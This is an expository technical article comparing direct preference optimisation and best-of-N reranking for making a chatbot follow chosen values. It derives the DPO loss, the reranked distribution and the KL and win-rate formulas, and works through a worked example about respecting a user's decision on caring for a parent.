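# Giving a chatbot chosen values: direct preference optimisation compared with inference-time reranking

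## Background: preference judgements, scorers and the two methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reranking are two ways of making a chatbot's replies follow chosen values, which are standards of conduct that its developer has picked, such as honesty or respect for the user's own decisions. In DPO, the developer gathers pairs of replies, marks the better reply in each pair, and fine-tunes the model (adjusts its internal weights by further training) until it favours the better kind. Reranking, or best-of-N, does not change the weights. Instead, the developer's software draws N replies to each message, rates them all and sends the user the one with the highest rating. Both methods start with the same existing chatbot, the reference model, and the quality of the judgements about replies limits how well either method works.

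### A chatbot as a distribution over replies

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the user's message and the reply so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, a message x brings the reply y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, with probability

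$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

So a chatbot can give different replies to the same message, and changing its behaviour means changing how often it gives each kind of reply.

Take a user who asks whether to quit a job to care for a parent. The developer's chosen value is respect for the user's own decisions, and the reference model's replies fall into three kinds:

| Kind of reply | What the user reads | Probability | Score |
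|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user decide | Questions about money, the parent's needs and the user's own wishes, with the options set out | 0.10 | 2 |
| Hedges | "It depends", and little else to go on | 0.30 | 1 |
| Tells the user what to do | A verdict | 0.60 | 0 |

The average score is 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.5. The three rows are a simplification to keep the arithmetic short, since a real chatbot can produce an enormous number of different replies.

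### From choices to scores and back

People can often pick the better of two replies more easily than an expert can write a good one, which is the reason that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for building on comparisons. The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt and two replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual bridge between such pairs and numerical scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

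$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the example, a judge prefers helping to hedging with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and helping to a verdict with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores changes none of them. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own and can't be compared with a score of 2 on another user's question.

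The formula also makes assumptions about the judges. It multiplies odds, so if helping beats hedging by 2.7 to 1 and hedging beats a verdict by 2.7 to 1, then helping must beat a verdict by 7.4 to 1. A group of judges whose preferences run in a circle does not fit the formula. The figure of 0.88 could come from one judge who wavers or from a population in which 12% of people firmly want a verdict, perhaps because they are exhausted and have already thought it over. Conventional DPO assumes that annotators share one set of preferences, as Liu, Fang and colleagues point out, and this tilts the trained model towards the majority.

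### Scorers

A scorer is whatever rates the candidate replies. One common kind is a reward model: a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of the next token. Its developer trains it on preference pairs by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Suppose the chosen reply helps the user decide and the rejected one gives a verdict. A reward model that scores them equally incurs a loss of 0.69. If it puts the chosen reply two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts it two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Over many pairs, training pushes the scores towards values whose differences reproduce the judges' choices. (DPO uses the same loss but lets the chatbot's own probabilities stand in for the reward model.)

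The other kind of scorer is a general language model with a written rubric. In *Olmo 3*, which describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the model Qwen3 32B to rate open-ended chat replies between 0 and 1. The ratings served as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and the software reinforces the ones that score well. Such ratings aren't necessarily Bradley-Terry scores. If they were treated that way, a gap between 0.9 and 0.4 would mean a 62% preference for the higher-rated reply, although the ratings may correspond to a near-certain preference. This doesn't affect reranking, which uses only the order of the candidates, but it does affect a method that feeds the numbers into the Bradley-Terry formula.

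### Two measures of change

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far a new distribution of replies π has moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over replies drawn from the new chatbot, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a method moves the three probabilities from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the divergence is 0.50 × ln 5 + 0.30 × ln 1 + 0.20 × ln(1/3), or about 0.59 nats. An unchanged chatbot has a divergence of zero, and one that always helped the user decide would have at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The 0.59 and 2.30 are minimums, because a chatbot may also change its wording or length within each kind of reply, and a three-way count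 misses that. Developers watch the divergence because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate on replies like those it was trained on, and a chatbot that drifts far from the reference model produces replies unlike them. Such a chatbot may also end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's reply to another's. For a single prompt, with the reference model as the opponent, it is

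$$W=\sum_{y,\,y'}\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,P(y\succ y')$$

and an evaluator averages it over many prompts. The result depends on the judge as well as on the chatbot. A strict judge who always prefers the higher score, and splits ties evenly, gives the shifted chatbot a win rate of 76%. A judge who wavers as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts gives the same chatbot 66%. Even a chatbot that always helped the user decide would reach only 80% with the wavering judge, so two win rates from different judges are not directly comparable.

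### From a written value to a signal

Neither method can use a written value such as "respect the user's own decisions" until somebody turns it into labels or scores. There are three usual ways to do this, and each loses some of the value's meaning.

Human labellers are the oldest source of preference judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. On a subset of the comparisons, the labellers still agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement is carelessness and some is a real difference of opinion about what makes a good summary, and a single label per pair is not enough to tell the two apart.

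A language model does the labelling in the second route. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chatbots, GPT-4o rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers averaged each reply's four ratings, chose the reply with the highest average and picked the rejected reply at random from those with lower averages. This reduces sixteen ratings to one ordered pair. A reply rated 2 for honesty and 5 for everything else averages 4.25, so it beats a reply rated 5 for honesty and 4, 4 and 3 for the rest, which averages 4.0. A developer whose chosen value was honesty would need the opposite order.

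A preference label also omits the size of the gap. In the caring example, "helping beats hedging" and "helping beats a verdict" produce the same kind of label, though the first gap is one point and the second is two. The Bradley-Terry model can recover the difference from repeated judgements if the judges waver, because a hundred such judges would split about 73 to 27 on the first pair and 88 to 12 on the second. A language model that gives the same verdict every time splits 100 to 0 on both, and the formula then sets no upper limit on either gap. Majority votes can similarly hide how much the judges disagreed. For a set of scenarios that bring two values into conflict, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used three model judges to mark the presence of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1 and kept the majority mark, so a split panel and a unanimous one can produce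 the same result.

Sometimes there are few examples of the desired conduct to label. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reduced the constitution that Anthropic published to describe how its chatbot Claude should behave to 66 concrete values. They then searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one reply followed a value clearly better than the other. They found enough to assemble 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. The other 17 had too few suitable pairs, so they dropped those values from DPO training.

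The third route skips pairs and has a model score replies directly against a rubric. This preserves how much better one reply is than another, but the scores depend heavily on the rubric's wording. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used rubrics for 20 randomly sampled values as rewards in reinforcement learning and measured how often the resulting models agreed with users when they should not have. Under a neutral rubric the rate was about 38%. Emphasising "self-expression" rather than suppressing it raised the rate, while emphasising "intellectual objectivity" lowered it, although neither value is explicitly about agreement. The experiment used neither DPO nor reranking, but a reranker with the same rubric would select replies using the same scores.

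Labels and scores also reflect criteria that nobody wrote down, above all length. When people improved summaries by shortening them, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 63% of the time. In newer data, Ettinger and colleagues found that their GPT-4.1 judge also tended to favour longer replies, and they capped the difference in length at 100 tokens in the chat portion of their pairs.

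### Early history

Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and released about 65,000 of the comparisons. Their main method was reinforcement learning on the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence. They also used best-of-N, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post and keeping the one with the highest score, to test how far they could optimise for a scorer before people stopped liking the results. Optimising for ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap, stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a lower quality than optimising for the reward models did. At equal average reward, people judged the summaries from best-of-N and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality, although the reinforcement-learning model had moved further from its starting point.

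A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used reranking as its main method. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, counting ties as half a win for each side. Labellers also gave other ratings, but the training used only their overall verdict. Judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after reinforcement learning against the same reward model. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Reranking needed no further training of the model that wrote the answers, but it required more computing for every question.

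Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They took the objective already used in reinforcement learning, a high score with a penalty for KL divergence, and showed that a developer could optimise it with a classification-style loss on the preference pairs alone. This removed the need to train a separate reward model or sample from the chatbot during training. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. All these figures describe outdated systems and can't be used to predict how a current chatbot would perform.

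### Where developers use the two methods now

DPO has become a standard stage in open training recipes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. DPO is a form of preference tuning. The developers of *Tulu 3* trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 preference pairs, using a variant of DPO that corrects for length. Olmo 3's chat models went through DPO on about 260,000 prompts, after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The order varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, as going through reinforcement learning first, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

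Preference tuning used to be mainly a way to fit a model to human values and tastes, but Ettinger and colleagues treat it as a way to gain capability as well. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs were built without anyone judging the replies. The chosen reply is always the one from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected reply is the one from a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B. This rule comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argued that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of the chosen reply. When Olmo 3's developers combined such pairs with others that GPT-4.1 had judged, the average benchmark score of a development model rose from 51.9 to 60.4. On the 32-billion-parameter chat model, however, the DPO stage lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. The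 fact that a chatbot has been trained with DPO is therefore not evidence that it has learned any particular value.

Small teams also use DPO for narrower purposes. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that writes dictionary-style definitions. The training used LoRA, a technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and each pass through the data took at most two hours. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* used DPO to train a separate set of LoRA weights for each target value.

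Reranking has partly moved from live conversations to the preparation of training data. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a project on web-browsing agents, describes a widely adopted strategy of sampling several outputs, keeping the best and fine-tuning the model on those. The *Tulu 3* pipeline does something similar when it uses the highest-rated of four replies as the chosen reply for DPO. Published recipes describe how developers train their models but not the software that serves them, so it is harder to establish how many chatbots rerank their replies while a user waits.

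## How direct preference optimisation changes a model

A developer who uses DPO starts with two identical copies of the reference model, freezes one and trains the other. For each preference pair, the software computes how probable the chosen and rejected replies are under both copies. It then adjusts the copy being trained to raise the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues derived this adjustment rule from an objective already used in reinforcement learning. Their derivation also identifies the chatbot that DPO is meant to produce and the conditions under which training would produce it.

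### From the objective to the loss

For a message x and a scoring function r, that objective is the average score less the KL penalty, and the best chatbot π is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Beta (β) is the number of points deducted from a model's score for each nat of divergence from the reference model. In the caring example with β = 1, the unchanged reference model earns 0.5 points and loses none. A chatbot that always helped the user decide would earn 2 points but lose at least 2.30, for a total of at most −0.30. The best chatbot must therefore lie somewhere between the two.

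To find it, Rafailov and colleagues put both terms under one average and collect everything into a single logarithm. The objective then becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}),\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all replies. Only the divergence depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best chatbot is π\* itself. This is an exponentially tilted distribution: multiply each reply's reference probability by exp(score/β), then divide by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1.

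The formula is no use as it stands, because Z(x) runs over every reply that the model could possibly write. DPO avoids computing it by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the message but not on the reply. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same message, so the term cancels. What remains on the right-hand side are four probabilities, all of which the software can compute. The last step is to put the trainable model π_θ, with weights θ, in place of the unknown π\*, and to choose the weights that make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen reply and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

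$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the score. When training begins, the two copies agree, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. When the margin between helping and giving a verdict reaches 2, the loss averages 0.37 over the wavering judges' choices, the lowest average any margin can give. The average can approach zero only if the judges are unanimous.

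### The caring example at different values of β

At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of helping by e² ≈ 7.39, of hedging by e ≈ 2.72 and of a verdict by 1. The products are 0.74, 0.82 and 0.60, and their sum is Z(x) ≈ 2.15. Dividing each product by Z(x) gives the second row of the table.

| β | Helps | Hedges | Tells the user what to do | Average score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
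| 5 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

All four rows are ideal solutions, which DPO would reach with perfect information and perfect optimisation. A training run on a finite number of pairs only approximates them. The range is still realistic, because Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments.

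The tilt multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so the result depends on how often that model already gives each kind of reply. If it helped the user decide once in a million replies, a factor of 7.39 would leave such replies very rare. The second row shows a milder case, in which hedging is still more common than helping although 73% of judges prefer helping. Hedging began three times as likely as helping, and a one-point advantage at β = 1 multiplies the ratio of helping to hedging by only 2.72. Helping overtakes hedging once β falls below about 0.91.

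Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the general condition. The ideal chatbot gives the preferred reply more often than the other one only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})}{\beta}$$

They call this a hidden assumption of DPO and argue that DPO and reinforcement learning pursue different objectives when it fails. That seems too strong, because Z(x) cancels whether or not the condition holds. In the β = 1 row, the condition fails for helping and hedging, yet the model still reproduces the judges' 73% exactly. The condition still matters to a developer because it shows that the gain from DPO is relative to the reference model. Whether the preferred conduct becomes the usual conduct depends on β and on how the model behaved before DPO.

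The derivation also requires β and the reference model to stay fixed, because otherwise there is no closed-form solution. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes later variants that instead adapt β to each batch of pairs or to each pair.

### What one training step does

Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single pair, that direction is

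$$\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(y^{-})-\hat r(y^{+})\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\Big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The bracketed term makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely, and the factor σ(…) scales the size of this update. The factor starts at 0.5 for every pair. It falls to 0.12 when r̂ is two points higher for the chosen reply than for the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 when r̂ is two points lower. The badly ordered pair therefore gets about seven times the weight of the well-ordered one, even if it looks badly ordered only because its label is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that a version of the method without this factor could make the model degenerate.

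"Badly ordered" refers to the order of the replies by r̂, which measures how much a reply's probability has changed since training began, rather than by raw probability. In the reference model, a verdict is six times as probable as helping, but r̂ is zero for both, so the pair counts as a tie. Later in training, a pair's effect on the model can fade while the rejected reply is still the more probable of the two.

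The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one preference label affects all of them. If both replies open with the same words, their gradients cancel over those words. After the replies diverge, every token of the preferred reply gets the same upward weight, whether it belongs to the question about the user's wishes or to a friendly greeting and a bulleted list. The label therefore doesn't distinguish the value being taught from the style of the preferred reply.

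The loss also doesn't specify how the gap between the two replies should widen. For helping and a verdict at β = 1, the ratio of probabilities has to rise from 1/6 to about 1.23. Training can do this by making helping more common, or by making both replies less common while reducing the verdict's probability by a larger factor. In the second case, the freed probability goes to replies that appear in no pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many studies in which DPO tended to push the probability of both replies towards zero, a failure known as likelihood displacement.

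### What has to hold for training to reach the ideal solution

The derivation assumes that judges share one set of scores and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from those scores, that there are enough pairs, and that the network can represent π\*. In practice, each assumption fails to some degree, and the consequences differ.

DPO assumes that all judges share the same scores for replies, which is false when their tastes differ. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed that DPO then orders replies, by how much each gains relative to the reference model, according to their Borda count, the probability that a randomly picked judge prefers a reply to a randomly drawn alternative. In one of their examples, a third of the judges strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer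 a medium length. Long and short summaries have higher average scores, but DPO favours the medium ones. The order can also depend on which alternatives the developer samples. In an example with two equally large groups of judges and three replies, raising the third reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reversed DPO's order of the other two. More data would not prevent this, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

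A shortage of pairs causes a different problem. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the ideal solution in terms of α, the share of judges who prefer the chosen reply:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y^{-}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

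For helping and hedging, α is 0.73, and at β = 1 the formula gives 1/3 × 2.72 ≈ 0.91, the ratio of 0.34 to 0.38. But most datasets record only one label per pair, which, taken literally, means α = 1 and an infinite ratio, however large β is. In a real training run, the ratio doesn't head towards infinity, partly because similar pairs with opposite labels offset one another and partly because the developer stops the run.

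When the judges' standard is simple, DPO can need more pairs than a separate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task with n comparisons in which the true score depends on only k of a reply's d features. DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of d/n, while a separate reward model that exploits the simplicity can reduce it to roughly (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and about 69/n, ignoring constant factors. The task is artificial, but a chosen value such as "do not decide for the user" may well be similarly simple.

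The closed-form solution also assumes that the network can set the probability of each reply independently. A real model has far fewer weights than possible replies, so changing the probability of one reply changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with a single weight and three replies that start out equally probable. Raising the weight makes reply A more common and reply B less common, and changes C only slightly. The true scores are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. If most of the pairs compare A with C, training raises the weight to put A above C, which makes B, the best reply, less common. The resulting model prefers the second-best reply and has a lower average score than the model it started from, even with an unlimited supply of clean labels. A large network is much more flexible, but the example shows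 that the outcome can depend on which replies are compared as well as on whether each label is correct.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how far actual training runs end up from the ideal, using the now outdated models GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They looked at training pairs for which the reference model gave the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one. In the Pythia run, which they describe in detail, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of these pairs when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, although the ideal solution would have reversed most of them. The loss partly explains this. If the rejected reply starts out e^c times as probable as the chosen one, the order flips only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). For helping and a verdict at β = 1, the threshold is 0.15. But a pair in a dataset consists of two particular texts, and a gap of 0.25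 nats per token over 200 tokens makes c = 50. At β = 0.1, the loss on such a pair would have to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007.

Training can affect a model even when it causes few reversals. Early in the Pythia run, the model's win rate rose along with the share of correctly ordered pairs. As the model moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell while that share kept rising. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

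### After training: one reply, changed weights and an implicit reward

The developer needs the frozen copy only during training. The trained model writes one reply per message, using the same amount of compute as before. Changing β or the chosen values requires another training run.

The same weights produce every reply, so the change applies to all prompts, including those unlike anything in the preference pairs. Training a model on family dilemmas, for example, also changes the model that helps a user with a tax form. The chosen value may not spread evenly, however. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that raising r̂ for one reply may leave r̂ unchanged, or even lower it, for a reply with the same meaning in different words.

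If the developer keeps the frozen copy, the two models together can score any reply, including one that a person or another model wrote. The score is the implicit reward, r̂. At the β = 1 solution of the caring example, it is 1.23 for helping, 0.23 for hedging and −0.77 for a verdict. These are the original scores of 2, 1 and 0, each lowered by 0.77, which is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can match any set of scores up to a constant for each message. Such constants affect neither the judges' choices nor the ideal chatbot. The implicit reward here ranks helping first, although the chatbot it comes from hedges more often than it helps. A developer could therefore rerank a DPO model's replies with that model's implicit reward and get more helping than by sending the first reply.

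An experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a model can learn to rank replies almost perfectly without learning to write correct ones. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen reply was a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a graph exactly once, and the rejected reply was not. The implicit reward was higher for the correct reply in 99.3% of the test pairs, yet the model did not write any correct cycles. This can happen because scoring all correct replies δ points above the others requires multiplying their total probability by at most exp(δ/β), so correct replies that start out extremely rare can stay rare.

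Razin and colleagues compared the implicit reward with a conventional reward model trained on the same data, with the same loss and starting model. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward was usually less accurate on new replies similar to those in the training data, and on paraphrased or translated replies. It did as well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not represent. They attribute its lower accuracy to its reliance on the particular tokens in a reply, whereas a conventional reward model uses the network's internal summary of the whole text.

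*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a similar result for preferences that vary between users. Each of its prompts calls for one of four differently styled replies. The implicit reward of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 DPO model ranked the fitting reply above a rival 55.4% of the time, and above all three rivals 31.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. The conventional Tulu 3 reward model of the same size did better, at 62.7% and 39.3%, but was not very reliable either.

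### How DPO differs from imitation and from reinforcement learning

A developer with preference pairs could also ignore the rejected replies and fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen ones. In the caring example, if each pair is two independent draws from the reference model and the judges choose between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities, many pairs will contain two verdicts, and one of them has to be the chosen reply. Of the chosen replies, 16% help, 37% hedge and 47% give a verdict. A model that imitated them perfectly would have the same shares, so verdicts would still be its most common kind of reply. With the same pairs and β = 1, DPO trains the model towards 34% help, 38% hedging and 28% verdicts, because it takes into account that verdicts lose most of their comparisons with other kinds of reply.

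Older experiments support this. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found that imitating the chosen summaries did not significantly improve their starting model, and Chen and colleagues found that it barely improved a model's ordering of the pairs. Imitation is still useful as preparation. When the replies in a dataset come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen ones and use the result as the reference model, so that the pairs are closer to what that model would write.

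Reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same objective as DPO but takes more steps. After the reward model is trained, the software repeatedly samples new replies from the chatbot, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate how to adjust the chatbot's weights. These estimates are noisy, whereas DPO's gradient can be computed exactly from the preference pairs, as Lambert points out. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs a critic, an additional model that estimates how well replies will score. Liu and colleagues list several newer algorithms that do not need one.

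Reinforcement learning tests the chatbot on the replies it currently writes, whereas DPO works from a fixed set of replies, which may come from an earlier version or a different model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this flexibility as an advantage, but notes that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much a given fall in the DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

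In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model can produce the same chatbot. Shi and colleagues compare them with unlimited data when one or both models are too limited for their task. If the chatbot cannot represent the ideal solution but the reward model can represent the true scores, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning, because it learns from the judgements without using a reward model. When both are limited, either method can do better.

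Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning has mostly worked better than DPO in practice. DPO did slightly better than PPO in the original 2023 experiments on summaries, with win rates of 61% and 57% against human-written ones. But in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) survey later academic, industrial and open-source comparisons and report that methods with a reward model and fresh replies consistently beat purely offline ones. They find this puzzling, because a reward model contains no information beyond what is in the preference pairs. They think the best-supported explanation is that recognising a good reply is often simpler than writing one. A simple standard is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among chatbots that do well by some such standard.

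The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment complicates this account. If learning to recognise good replies were harder for a model that must also write them, the implicit reward should have been less accurate than the conventional reward model. It was slightly more accurate (99.3% against 98.0%). On this task, DPO had difficulty turning an accurate ranking into correct replies. Nobody ran reinforcement learning on the same task, so it is unknown whether fresh replies would have closed the gap, or whether correct cycles were too rare for the model to produce any to learn from.

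## How reranking changes the replies users receive

For each message, a reranker draws N replies from the unchanged reference model and sends the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The draws must be random and independent. If the software always took the most likely next token, all N replies would be identical and reranking would have no effect. The replies users receive follow a new distribution, which has an exact formula.

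### The distribution that reranking produces

Take a reply y, and let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from the reference model scores no higher than y. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ᴺ, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(y)ᴺ. The winner therefore has y's score with probability

$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^{-}(y)^N$$

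Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for the case in which no two replies share a score. If several replies share a score, the formula gives their combined probability, so it also works for the three kinds of reply in the caring example. The user gets a verdict only if all N draws are verdicts, which has probability 0.6ᴺ. The user gets help with the decision if at least one draw helps, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ. In the remaining cases, the user gets a hedging reply.

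| N | Helps | Hedges | Tells the user what to do | Average score | Win rate (strict judge) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.21 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.19 | below 0.01 | 1.81 | 91% | 1.62 |
| 64 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 2.00 | 95% | 2.29 |

Verdicts disappear quickly, while hedging becomes more common at first, before helping replaces it. The divergences here are exact because the scorer in the example gives all helpful replies the same score, and breaking ties at random preserves the mix of wordings within each kind of reply.

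### Win rate and KL divergence without ties

A real reward model rarely gives two different texts the same score. If the score is continuous and there are no ties, the win rate and the divergence depend only on N.

For the win rate, imagine N + 1 draws from the reference model, with N going to the reranker and one serving as the opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the best of the lot, so the opponent wins once in N + 1 times. By the scorer's own ranking, the reranked reply wins with probability

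$$W=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

For the divergence, let u be a reply's rank, meaning the share of the reference model's replies that score below it. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The best of N draws has rank density N uᴺ⁻¹, so each reply has become N uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, and the average of log u under the new density is −1/N, which gives

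$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 16, the win rate is 16/17, or about 94%, and the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Increasing N to 64 raises the win rate to 98% and the divergence to 3.17 nats.

Neither formula depends on the quality of the scorer. A scorer that gave each text a fixed but meaningless number would also produce 94% and 1.84 nats, although a person reading the replies would notice no improvement. The win rate is evidence about the chosen values only if someone or something other than the scorer judges the replies.

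Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when N times the probability of the selected reply is well below 1, so that the same text is unlikely to turn up twice. It is far too high when that product is well above 1. The formula is usually accurate for long chat replies because any particular text is so improbable. When a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already a loose bound at about 20 draws.

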